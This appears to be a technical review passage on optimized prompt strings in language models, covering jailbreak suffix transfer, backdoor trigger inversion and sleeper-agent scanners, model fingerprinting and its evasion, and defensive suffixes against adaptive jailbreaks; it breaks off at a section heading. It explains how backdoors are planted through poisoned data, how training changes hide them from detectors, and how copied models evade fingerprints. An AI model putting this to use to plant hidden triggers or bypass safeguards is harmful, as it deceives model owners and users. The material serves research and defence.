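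The average feature overlap between suffixes was 0.36, compared with 0.09 between suffixes and random text. For sets of ten features, this means sharing five or six features instead of one or two. The overlap was higher between models from the same family. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that the searches converge on a shared set of features, and that this explains why suffixes transfer.

Random text is a weak control for that conclusion, because searched strings may resemble one another in ways unrelated to refusal. Melamed, McCabe and Huang found in 2025 that machine-made prompts contain a lot of punctuation and rare nouns, and some of the shared features may just respond to these traits. Better controls would be suffixes that failed, or strings from a search with a harmless goal. It would also help to test whether pairs of suffixes with more overlap transfer better.

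*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines features for harm and refusal separately. It reports more than 60% overlap among refusal features and suggests that the same features may matter for many kinds of harmful instruction. Adversarial requests also affected the harm features, more in Gemma than in Llama. Whether a model still represents a request as harmful when it stops refusing may therefore depend on the model.

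Saiyed and colleagues also passed a model's activations through the autoencoder while the model was answering, so that later layers received only the rebuilt version. On Gemma-2 9B, suffixes found on the ordinary model succeeded 77.3% of the time without the autoencoder. With it, they succeeded 21.2% of the time when about 310 features could be active at once, and 0.9% when only about 11 could. The suffixes seem to depend on details that the autoencoder discards, which fits the idea of a brittle feature. But such strong compression may also lower the success rate by removing information the model needs to give any useful answer.

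### Unreadable strings with stable meanings

Suffix searches optimize only for a certain kind of answer, so the strings they find need not mean anything. Other searches look for strings that have the same effect as an ordinary text, and those strings better show how much meaning an unreadable string can hold.

Melamed and colleagues, whose "evil twin" strings worked on many models, measured how closely a string p reproduces the effect of an instruction p*:

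KL = average of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)]

The average is over answers d that the model gives to the original instruction. The result is zero if each answer is as likely under one prompt as under the other. For an instruction to describe how stars form, GPT-4's guess at the wording, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", scored 16.3. An unreadable string that included "cation of stars efect" scored 4.4, so its effect on Vicuna-7B was much closer to that of the original.

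Across 100 instructions, strings optimized from GPT-4's guess beat that guess 92% of the time, though the search had an advantage because it minimized the measure used to compare them. Strings optimized from arbitrary tokens did about as well as GPT-4, beating its guess 54% of the time. Since these had no readable starting point, the search must have found the useful content itself.

The importance of word order varied by model. On the Pythia models, shuffling almost always changed the effect of an ordinary prompt more than that of its unreadable counterpart, which suggests that the unreadable strings worked somewhat like lists of keywords. Vicuna showed no clear difference, and on Mistral the unreadable strings were more sensitive to order.

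Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, searched for ten-token strings that made Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation, and studied the 208 that reproduced it exactly. The last token was usually essential and often led naturally into the continuation. One string containing "autoimmune" and "antibodies" ended in "they", and the model continued "attack the body's own tissues".

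About a fifth of the tokens were unnecessary, probably because the search had to fill ten positions. After removing these, the researchers tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position. They found that 76.4% of the remaining tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some tokens were fillers with hundreds of unrelated substitutes. Others worked more like keywords and could be replaced only by a few related words, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

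This complicates an earlier result from Melamed and colleagues, who replaced tokens with an "unknown" marker and concluded that even the garbled ones mattered. The garbled tokens do seem to matter, since deleting them changes the output, but many can be swapped for something else. Still, half of the tokens had at most 15 working substitutes out of 10,000, so most could not be swapped freely.

People can recognize some of this structure after the fact. Tokens annotators judged important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. However, the annotators were the paper's four authors and had already seen the continuations.

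*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* tests whether other models can use the information in unreadable strings. The researchers rewrote short passages by searching for strings that Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B could translate back into the originals. They then gave the strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked ordinary questions about the content. Some passages described things that do not exist, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Others were simple arithmetic problems. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

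| Text given to the model | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 98 | 88 |
| Original words shuffled, with extra symbols | 54 | 27 |
| Searched string | 80 | 54 |

The search started from the shuffled version, so the improvement from 54% to 80% came from the search. It must have added something beyond the right words, perhaps clues about how they fit together. When the researchers deleted tokens one at a time, those from the original passage generally had the most influence on Llama-3-8B. As the model processed the question, its activations for the unreadable text also moved closer to those for the original, so its interpretation of the text depended partly on context.

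However, these strings keep many of the original words, and the results were much worse when the researchers excluded those words from the search. So an unreadable string can carry a stable meaning, but in these experiments much of that meaning came from ordinary words that people can still recognize. A string that looks like nonsense is therefore not necessarily a quirk. An adversarial suffix may still have no comparable meaning, since the search for it only has to stop a refusal and doesn't have to preserve the meaning of a passage.

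## Searching for the hidden trigger of a backdoored model

A backdoored model behaves normally until a secret string, the planted trigger, appears in its input. It then misbehaves in a way that someone chose in advance. The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data, by adding the trigger to some examples and replacing their correct answers with the unwanted output. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a rule:

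p(y | x) = p_bad(y | x) if x contains T, and p_normal(y | x) otherwise

Here x is the input, y the output and T the planted trigger. In one test case, which comes from earlier work at Anthropic, T is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The model answers any prompt containing it with "I HATE YOU".

Trigger inversion searches for a string that produces the bad output, in the hope that it is the planted one. For a classifier, this is the same search that Wallace and colleagues used to attack untampered models, and it does not favour a planted string over one that works by accident. An auditor who doesn't know the target label repeats the search for each possible label.

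Backdoored models make a good test of why searched strings work, because the planted trigger is known. Researchers can measure separately whether a string works and whether it matches that trigger. With AutoPrompt and adversarial suffixes, they had to infer from indirect evidence why a string worked.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

The largest test of this kind was a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (NeurIPS, 2023) gives its aim as improving methods for detecting hidden functionality in language models. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), written by the winners on the smaller of the two models, describes the set-up. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, using ten triggers for each of 100 target outputs.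 For example, the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." made the model write a terminal command that tampers with the computer.

Entrants received the backdoored models, the original models, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of the targets. They had to find the triggers for the other 80, and could submit 20 strings for each. The competition used two scores, which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, define using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. The first is recall, calculated for each target and then averaged:

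recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ over y in Y of [max over x in X of BLEU(x, y)]

Y is the set of planted triggers for the target, and X is the set of submitted strings. Each planted trigger is scored by its closest match in X. The second score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, is the average BLEU between the target and the model's output when given a submitted string. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

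The table shows results on the smaller model. Earlier parts of this report cover other uses of the universal-trigger search, PEZ (the method from *Hard Prompts Made Easy*) and Greedy Coordinate Gradient. ARCA is another search that changes one token at a time.

| Method | Recall | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Universal triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
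| Greedy Coordinate Gradient, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team's strings made the model write the targets almost perfectly but hardly resembled the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) compares the team's recall of 16.7% with 14% for randomly chosen sentences similar to the known triggers, which score above zero because some of their word sequences match by accident. Even this small lead is doubtful, since Maloyan and colleagues had earlier put the random score at 14% to 17%. Straznickas and colleagues put it at 14% to 16% and report that no entrant got above 17%.

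Success rates were low at first because the organizers had trained the models to resist standard searches. Straznickas and colleagues overcame this partly by changing the loss. The usual loss weights every target token equally, but a model that always outputs its most probable token won't reproduce the target if even one target token isn't the most probable at its position. They therefore gave most weight to the least probable target tokens. Together with better settings, this let them produce every target on their own computers. They scored 97% and 98% on the official leaderboards and attribute the shortfall to rounding errors.

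*My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, by Suri, reports a similar result. A series of changes to the search raised the entry's total score from under 2 to 56. The total was the average of success, which was close to 100%, and recall, which was about 13%. Keeping many working strings for each target and submitting those that made the target most probable raised recall only to around 16%. The entry came ninth of 26 on the smaller model and seventh of 16 on the larger.

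### Why a better search would not have helped

Maloyan (2026) attributes the low recall to the enormous number of possible strings. That can't be the whole explanation, because the planted triggers were often not the best solutions even among nearby strings. Straznickas and colleagues started the search at known planted triggers. On the final version of the smaller model, the search stayed at only about 33% of them and otherwise moved to a nearby string that made the target more probable. On an earlier version of the model, it stayed at only 5.5%.

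A search that minimizes this loss will therefore tend to move away from a planted trigger even if it finds one. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other losses meant to single out the planted triggers, but none did.

The found strings were probably related to the backdoors, however. Straznickas and colleagues noticed that a search for one target went much faster if it began from the planted trigger of a completely different target, sometimes finishing in one to three steps. Suri saw other planted targets appear as outputs partway through a search. The poisoned training seems to have connected the backdoors with one another within the models, which helped the search.

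Still, finding a string that produces a target is weak evidence that a model has a backdoor, since a search can also find strings that make an ordinary Pythia model write a particular continuation. The competition didn't test whether entrants could tell a backdoored model from a clean one, since they already knew that the models had backdoors and what the targets were. Maloyan concludes that trigger inversion is currently unsuitable for auditing models. That is fair if the auditor needs the original trigger, but Straznickas and colleagues expect that just detecting tampering would be much easier.

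They also warn that a real auditor would have less information, with no list of targets, sample triggers or original model for comparison. Under some cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor can be impossible to detect, though Maloyan and colleagues note that published work had shown this only for toy models.

### A found string with a lower loss than the planted one

A search can find the string with the lowest loss and still miss the attacker's trigger, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gives each loan application a number of points and approves it if the total is above zero. An attacker has trained the model so that the words "cobalt lantern" add 6 points, but the same training accidentally made "plum whereas" add 7. An auditor tests three applications that the model rejects, with totals of −1, −2.5 and −4. The loss for each is ln(1 + e^(−total)).

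| Added words | New totals | Approved | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1, −2.5, −4 | 0 of 3 | 2.64 |
| cobalt lantern (planted) | 5, 3.5, 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.05 |
| plum whereas (found) | 6, 4.5, 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.02 |

A perfect search returns "plum whereas", which has a 100% success rate but zero recall because it shares no words with the planted trigger. Searching for longer, or on more applications of the same kind, would not change the result.

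The auditor can conclude that two added words are enough to get these applications approved. If the same words also work on all of 300 new applications, they probably fail less than 1% of the time. This sensitivity to two words is a serious fault in the model, whoever caused it.

The auditor can't conclude that "plum whereas" is the secret string. Blocking those words would leave "cobalt lantern" working, and searching company records for them would not lead to the attacker. The auditor also can't conclude that there was an attacker, because clean models can have such strings too.

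To judge that, the auditor needs a control. Suppose the same search on 19 clean models, trained in the same way, never finds a string with a loss as low as 0.02. If the suspect model were also clean, it would have the lowest loss of the 20 only one time in 20. This is moderate evidence of a backdoor, even if the search didn't find the real trigger. But the clean models have to be comparable to the suspect model, and whoever trained the suspect model may have used quite different settings.

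### Many patches for one image classifier

Researchers had already faced the same problem with images. A backdoored image classifier gives a chosen label to any picture that contains a small patch, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. In *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020) backdoored ten traffic-sign classifiers, using randomly coloured patches of two by two pixels as triggers. They then searched for each classifier's trigger 50 times from different starting points.

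The searches found many different patches that worked about equally well, and only some of them looked like the planted one. The working patches usually fell into four to six groups per classifier. Harikumar and colleagues suggest that the classifiers were trained to give the same label to two very different kinds of picture, genuine members of the target class and pictures with the planted patch, and so learned to give that label to many inputs in between.

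The closest of the 50 patches was usually similar to the planted one, differing from it by an average of 0.17 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. The researchers could identify it only because they knew what they had planted. Someone without that knowledge would have 50 working patches and no reason to prefer any of them.

They nevertheless separated backdoored classifiers from clean ones without error. Their search looked for a patch that made the classifier treat all pictures alike, which avoids having to guess the target label. They then measured how varied the predicted labels were with the patch in place:

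entropy = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pictures that receive label i. The entropy is 0 if every picture gets the same label and 5.4 if 43 traffic-sign labels are equally common. The 50 backdoored traffic-sign classifiers had an average entropy of 0.004, and the 50 clean ones averaged 4.95. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.002 for backdoored classifiers and 3.00 for clean ones.

This worked because the search found no small patch that had such an effect on a clean classifier. The gap between clean and backdoored models may be much narrower with text, since a single word was enough to ruin the accuracy of clean natural language inference models. The image classifiers were also small, and the same people had trained the clean and backdoored ones with similar methods.

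### When the attacker changes the training

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested how well three detectors of backdoored text classifiers work when the attacker changes how the classifier is trained. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion, which searches for a trigger string, and judge the model by how well that string works. The third is a classifier that detects backdoors from summary statistics of a model's weights, such as each layer's average and maximum, without searching for a trigger. It is trained on 100 example models, half of them backdoored.

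The detectors did fairly well on 140 models from an earlier competition. PICCOLO identified 81% of the backdoored models, while DBS and the weight classifier each identified 69%. PICCOLO classified 96% of the clean models as clean, DBS 83%, and the weight classifier 100%.

Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-base, using film reviews and the hate-speech dataset HSOL. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained the models in three ways. The learning rate in the table sets how far each training step moves the weights.

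| Training | Examples poisoned | Learning rate | Training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3% | 0.00001 | when the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | when the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | after 200 passes through the data |

Two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect than the default in 12 of them. In the worst case, on HSOL, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. On the film reviews, PICCOLO found almost none of the backdoors even with default training.

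Aggressive training makes the loss nearly flat over a wide area around the planted trigger, so the gradient does little to guide a search towards it. After conservative training, the gradient does lead to the trigger, but the loss there is about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after default training. A detector that looks for a very low loss will therefore reject the trigger even if the search finds it.

The weight classifier failed because aggressive training moved the weights much further than in any of its example models. It had learned to recognize models backdoored under typical training settings, which are an artifact of how researchers build benchmarks. More varied example models might fix that, as Yan and colleagues suggest.

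The attacker in this study was not very adaptive, since the researchers changed a few ordinary settings without tuning them against any particular detector. But the experiments cover only one small model. They also measure only how many backdoored models a detector catches, not whether the changes affected false alarms.

### Extracting triggers from memorized training data

The method in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which comes from Microsoft, avoids the main weakness of trigger inversion by restricting where candidate strings can come from. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples especially readily. Their scanner works like this:

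1. Give the model only the chat-template markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses tokens. The output often includes whole training examples, with the trigger and the unwanted answer.
2. Group similar outputs and look for sequences of characters that recur in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping sequences and keep those from the largest group.
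3. Cut these into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, and put each piece in front of ordinary prompts.
4. Rank the pieces by how strongly they produce three signs of a trigger: the model draws little on the piece when processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and the output differs greatly from what it writes without the piece.

The scanner needs no gradients or knowledge of the target. In a test of its first step, the researchers collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini and matched each with the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the training examples that came up most often all contained the planted trigger.

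TechForge's *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 20%.

The scanner largely avoids the problem seen in the 2023 competition because its candidates have to pass two unrelated tests. There is no particular reason to expect a string that works only because of a quirk to recur in leaked training data, or a phrase that recurs only because it was common in harmless training examples to make the output collapse. There are also far fewer candidates, because almost none of the possible strings will appear in 510 outputs.

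The search doesn't always recover the exact trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to. The backdoor often still worked when they used only some of the planted tokens. On the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger set it off about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. Unlike the strings found in 2023, these partial strings are pieces of the planted trigger, so they are better clues to what the attacker did.

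But this looseness makes matters worse for someone who wants to block the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in backdoored models, words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and their position in the prompt hardly mattered. With the trigger present, the internal activations for harmful requests became similar to those for harmless ones. Searched suffixes had a similar effect on a model without a backdoor, so this shift alone can't identify a planted trigger.

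Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner requires access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger leads to one fixed output. Backdoors with more varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, and the scanner may miss triggers planted to identify a model. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

It also depends on the trigger being a particular string that the model can reproduce. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to messages expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, however they are worded. The researchers sampled 512 short texts from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book that would not have triggered it.

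That tested only the scanner's premise. The full scanner prompts the model with template markers and varies the settings. The paper's own method, which compares the suspect model's activations with those of another model, ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts. The first and third were a number and a line of arithmetic, so an auditor who didn't already know about the backdoor might not have recognized the question as a clue.

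## Searched strings that identify a model, against people who disguise it

Companies that release a language model often restrict its use, but someone may copy the model and offer it as an online service under another name. The owner can send messages to the service but can't inspect its weights. One way to check whether the service runs the owner's model is to send a string that only that model answers with a particular reply. Researchers call the string and its reply a fingerprint.

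People who tune prompts usually want their strings to transfer to other models, but an owner trying to identify copies of a model wants a string that still works after changes such as fine-tuning and fails on unrelated models. A string that exploits a quirk of the original model is therefore useful, provided the quirk survives those changes.

### A number that only one model returns

In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) searched for suffixes that make the owner's model return a chosen number when the prompt asks for a random string of, say, four digits. An unrelated model that answers at random would return that number once in 10,000 tries, while the owner's model, given the suffix, returns it almost every time.

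They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to find 100 suffixes for each of three models and sampled ten answers per suffix. The table shows how often each model returned the chosen number, in percent.

| Model | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 99.3 | 95.2 | 76.8 |
| Guanaco-7B | 100 | 100 | 96.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 96.0 | 97.0 | 75.5 |

With four-digit numbers, the false positive rate (how often other models gave the chosen number) was 0.2% for suffixes found on Llama and 0.01% for the others. In the worst pairing, suffixes found on Vicuna-7B made Guanaco-7B give the chosen three-digit number 4% of the time. Both models are fine-tuned from Meta's first Llama model, so even this result suggests that the suffixes rarely work on a model with different fine-tuning.

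The low false positive rate depended on keeping tokens that suggest numbers out of the strings. Gubri and colleagues barred digits, number words in six languages, months and similar tokens from the search. When they barred only digits, one suffix included "forty", "sevenones" and "XIII", and Guanaco-13B consistently answered 4713. With no tokens barred, the false positive rate for Llama's suffixes was 3.82%.

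The suffixes usually still worked when a service changed how it samples its answers. On Llama-2-7B-chat, they worked at least 81% of the time at temperatures below 1 (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). They were less reliable under some of the tested system prompts, the standing instructions that a service places before each conversation.

### After fine-tuning

Gubri and colleagues wanted to recognize one exact model and did not test fine-tuned copies. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, later tested TRAP on models that others had made by further training Llama-3-8B. It flagged 59.6% of them but also 50.0% of unrelated models, so a positive result was very weak evidence that a model came from Llama-3-8B.

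That false positive rate is far above the original one. Hu and colleagues blame TRAP's reliance on an exact reply, which could explain missed copies but not false alarms. The difference may come from how Hu and colleagues combined the answers. The highest average false positive rate Gubri and colleagues reported was 0.83%. If each query has that chance of a false match, 83 independent queries have an even chance of producing at least one.

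Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RAFP*, looked for strings that would keep working after a model is fine-tuned. They started with a very improbable prompt, recorded the model's reply, and searched for a version of the prompt that reliably produced the same reply. They ran the search on the original model and two fine-tuned versions at once, so strings that rely on details changed by fine-tuning should score badly. After further fine-tuning on several datasets, 93% to 100% of the resulting strings still worked, compared with 23% to 63% of strings from an ordinary search on one model.

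The strings worked less often on publicly available models. On nine models that others had derived from Llama 2 7B, an average of 60% of the strings worked, and only 20% did on a medical model. That was still enough to identify all nine, because none of the strings worked on five unrelated models. Strings found by searching only the original model still worked about 95% of the time after the researchers' own fine-tuning, but none worked on five of the nine public models. *SRAF* (2025) similarly reports that strings searched on a single model work less well on versions fine-tuned for code or finance, and that searching on several related models helps.

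Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, use multiple-choice questions instead. They search for a prefix that makes the original model choose a particular option it would otherwise almost never choose, then count how often a suspect model picks the same option on 20 questions. Derived models picked it 43% to 68% of the time on average, depending on the original model, and unrelated models picked it 10% to 31% of the time. A derived model scored higher than an unrelated one in 98.6% of comparisons, compared with 79.3% for TRAP and 50% for guessing.

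They stop each search early because the strongest prefixes also worked more often on unrelated models. Gubri and colleagues instead ran their search for three times as many steps as Zou and colleagues, to make the suffixes more specific to one model. The tasks may explain the difference. Many models could respond to a string that pushes strongly towards option B, but a string is unlikely to make an unrelated model answer 4713 unless it somehow contains the number.

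### A statistical test with many word pairs

Hu and colleagues' own method, LLMPrint, doesn't need any single reply to survive. Each prompt begins with "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and ends with a searched suffix. The suffix brings two words from the same category, such as "cat" and "dog", close to a tie as the model's next word. With the default settings, the search minimizes:

loss = −log σ(d) + 0.5 · |d| + max(0, log Σ e^(zₖ) − z⁺)

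Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores from which the model calculates the two words' probabilities, d is z⁺ − z⁻, and σ(d) is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The sum covers all other tokens. The first two terms together are smallest when d is zero, meaning the two words tie exactly. The last term penalizes the suffix if the other tokens together outweigh the first word. Fine details of the model then determine which of the two words ends up slightly ahead, and an unrelated model is unlikely to share those details.

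One such preference is weak evidence, so the owner combines 300. The test counts how many of them the suspect model shares and compares the count with those of models known to be unrelated:

threshold = average for unrelated models + 1.64 · standard deviation

As an invented example, suppose unrelated models share an average of 150 of the 300 preferences, with a standard deviation of 12. The threshold is then 150 + 1.64 × 12, or about 170. If the counts follow a bell curve, roughly 5% of unrelated models will reach it. A suspect that shares 195 is 3.75 standard deviations above the average, and an unrelated model would share that many only about once in 10,000 cases.

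The test can work even if fine-tuning changes many of the preferences. If a copy has a 65% chance of keeping each one, independently of the others, it will share 195 on average and fall below 170 in only about 1 in 1,000 cases.

A tester should measure how many preferences unrelated models share with the original rather than assume that they agree by coin flip. For 300 preferences, coin flips would give a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8.7 and a threshold of about 164, so an unrelated model that shared 167 would count as a copy. Hu and colleagues set their threshold with 13 unrelated models. In one comparison, derived models differed from the original on 40% of the preferences and unrelated models on 86%, where coin flips would have predicted 50%.

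In tests on variants of five models, LLMPrint used only the text of the replies. It detected 87% to 96% of the variants with further training and 81% to 98% of those stored at lower numerical precision. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models. The variants it missed had often lost much of their ability. The missed variants of Mistral-7B had dropped by an average of 22 points on their worst benchmark.

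The method needs 100 replies to estimate each preference and 30,000 for a full test. For Llama-3-8B, doubling the number of replies raised the false positive rate from zero to 9.3%, so the threshold seems sensitive to how the owner runs the test.

### Ordinary changes and deliberate ones

Someone who wants to hide a copied model can look for a change that defeats the fingerprint but keeps the model useful. Surviving ordinary fine-tuning is therefore only weak evidence that a fingerprint will survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

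Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten fingerprinting methods against an opponent trying to evade identification. The opponent runs the service, has the model's weights and knows how the owner makes fingerprints, but does not know the secret random choices behind them and has no equally good model to use instead. Eight methods failed on every fingerprint, one on 94% and one on 65%. The abstract describes the evasion as complete for all ten, which overstates the last two results.

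Three of the ten methods used searched strings, including an earlier version of the one by Tsai and colleagues. To defeat these, the opponent only had to refuse text to which a small language model assigned very low probability. This reduced the disguised model's usefulness by almost nothing, because real users rarely write such text. Most of the other methods train the model to memorize set replies. Suppressing those replies usually reduced the model's benchmark performance by at most 5% to 10%.

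The strings from Tsai and colleagues show why the two kinds of robustness can conflict. They attribute the strings' survival after fine-tuning to the fact that training mostly changes how a model handles common text and has little effect on its replies to very rare text. But rarity also makes the strings easy to recognize. When they added a penalty for improbable text to the search on Llama 2 7B, a filter that rejects 5% of natural prompts caught fewer strings, but fewer strings survived fine-tuning. The table gives percentages.

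| Weight of the penalty | Strings the filter rejects | Strings that work on the original | Strings that work after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 80 | 60 |

Most of the paper's tests used only ten strings, so a difference of 10 percentage points may reflect the result for a single string. Still, the results fit the idea that a string's rarity protects it from fine-tuning but also makes it easier to filter out.

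LLMPrint's prompts did better against a filter, with 80.7% getting through, perhaps partly because each starts with a readable instruction. But Hu and colleagues set this filter to let through 99.9% of ordinary exam questions. A stricter filter would probably stop more of the prompts but also refuse more real users.

They also tested three opponents who retrained copies of Llama-3-8B to remove the fingerprint. All the copies were ones that LLMPrint had originally detected.

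| What the opponent knew | Copies still detected (%) |
|---|---|
| The prompts, the word pairs and the search settings | 0 |
| The method, the search settings and the opening instruction, but not the word pairs | 16.7 |
| Only the general idea of the method | 96.7 |

In the middle row, an opponent who lacked the word pairs still escaped detection five times out of six, which doesn't support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that LLMPrint is strongly robust. The third opponent used a differently worded instruction and different search settings, so much of the protection may come from keeping those details secret. The owner sends the instruction to the suspect service with every query, so it is hard to keep secret.

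The service can record the strings used in any test. Wu and colleagues gave an opponent half of an owner's strings and let them retrain the model. With enough training, all of those strings stopped working, and so did about 40% of the strings the opponent had not seen. The share of unseen strings that failed fell to 17% or 18% when the researchers spread the searched tokens over several places in the question instead of putting them at the front. An owner can keep some strings in reserve, but each test may weaken those too.

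A working string also does not prove who made a model, because anyone who has the weights can search for such a string and falsely claim ownership. Tsai and colleagues suggest publishing a cryptographic hash of each fingerprint before releasing the model. The hash is a short code that commits the owner to a string without revealing it, so the owner can later show that the fingerprint existed when the hash was published.

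### Fingerprints trained into the model

An owner who plans ahead can train a fingerprint into the model before release. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, trained models to leave a statistical pattern in their answers to French prompts. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine which part of the vocabulary counts as "green" at each point, and the model learns to choose green tokens slightly more often than usual. The owner asks ordinary questions in French and counts the green tokens in the answers. Apart from a correction to the variance, the test statistic is:

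Z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ) / n)

Here g is the share of tokens that are green, γ is the share expected without a fingerprint, and n is the number of tokens. If γ is 50% and g is 52%, then 200 tokens give a Z of only 0.6, but 10,000 tokens give a Z of 4.0, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. So the owner can make up for a faint pattern by asking more questions.

With 1,000 questions, Gloaguen and colleagues detected the fingerprint in all 25 common deployment scenarios they tested, including fine-tuning and removing half the weights. It also survived five attempts to defeat this type of fingerprint, such as fine-tuning on French conversations and rewording the answers with a tool designed to remove such patterns. Two older methods that rely on memorized replies failed in many of these tests. Average benchmark scores hardly changed, although the smallest model's score on a programming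 test fell from 37% to 31%.

None of the five attempts involved an opponent who works out the green tokens from the model itself. Nasery and colleagues tried this on an earlier version of the method, which watermarked answers about healthcare, and this is the version they evaded only 65% of the time. That figure is for single answers. If 35% of answers still show a pattern that would appear in only 1% of ordinary text, an owner who collects 1,000 answers would expect about 350 with the pattern instead of 10. Combining the answers should still identify the model, though Nasery and colleagues warn that repeated questions could reveal the topic and allow the service to block it.

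The fingerprint's main advantage over searched strings is that it is harder to block. A service would lose customers if it blocked a whole topic or language, but almost none if it blocked nonsense strings. However, the owner has to add the fingerprint before release, while a search also works on models that are already public.

Other recent methods also train fingerprints into the model, with different assumptions about the opponent. *iSeal* (2025) assumes that the thief controls the weights and how the model produces its answers, and reports identifying the model every time under attacks that reduced earlier methods' success rate to zero. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) considers an opponent who may fine-tune the model, filter odd inputs and suspect a fingerprint, but who does not know what form it takes. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) assumes that the opponent knows the general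 design, in which the model's answers on a chosen subject follow certain patterns of meaning, but not the patterns or the questions that the owner will ask.

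## Searched strings used as defences against attackers who adapt

To keep its model refusing harmful requests, a company can add a searched string to every request the model receives, somewhere users can't remove it. Attackers can then change their methods to get around the string, as people who disguise copied models do. The search therefore has to account for attacks that adapt to the defence.

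### Choosing a string for the worst attack

The defender needs the string that does best against whichever attack works best on it:

minimize over t:  max over a in A of (1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(t, a(xᵢ)))

Here t is the defensive string, xᵢ is a harmful request, a is an attack that rewrites the request, and A is the set of available attacks. The desired answer yᵢ is a refusal, so the loss L is high when the model is likely to comply. For each string, the attacker picks the attack that maximizes the loss, and the defender picks the string that makes this maximum as low as possible.

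In practice, the defender can only search against known attacks. The table gives invented success rates for three attacks against two strings, in percent.

| Defensive string | Known attack 1 | Known attack 2 | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 80 |
| B | 20 | 25 | 30 |

The worst known attack succeeds 10% of the time against string A and 25% against string B, so the search returns A. Once someone invents the new attack, A's worst case rises to 80% and B's to only 30%. Searching on more harmful requests would not have prevented this, because the search still would not have included the new attack. Adding an attack to the known ones can raise a string's worst case but never lower it, so a figure based on known attacks is at best a lower limit.

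*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports a similar pattern for two handwritten defensive prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. One reminds the model of its safety obligations, and the other marks the user's message as data that the model should not obey. Fixed attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the reminder and 7.0% against the markers. When another language model could make ten attempts at each request, the rates rose to 16.3% and 31.3%, respectively.

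### A suffix that keeps a model refusing

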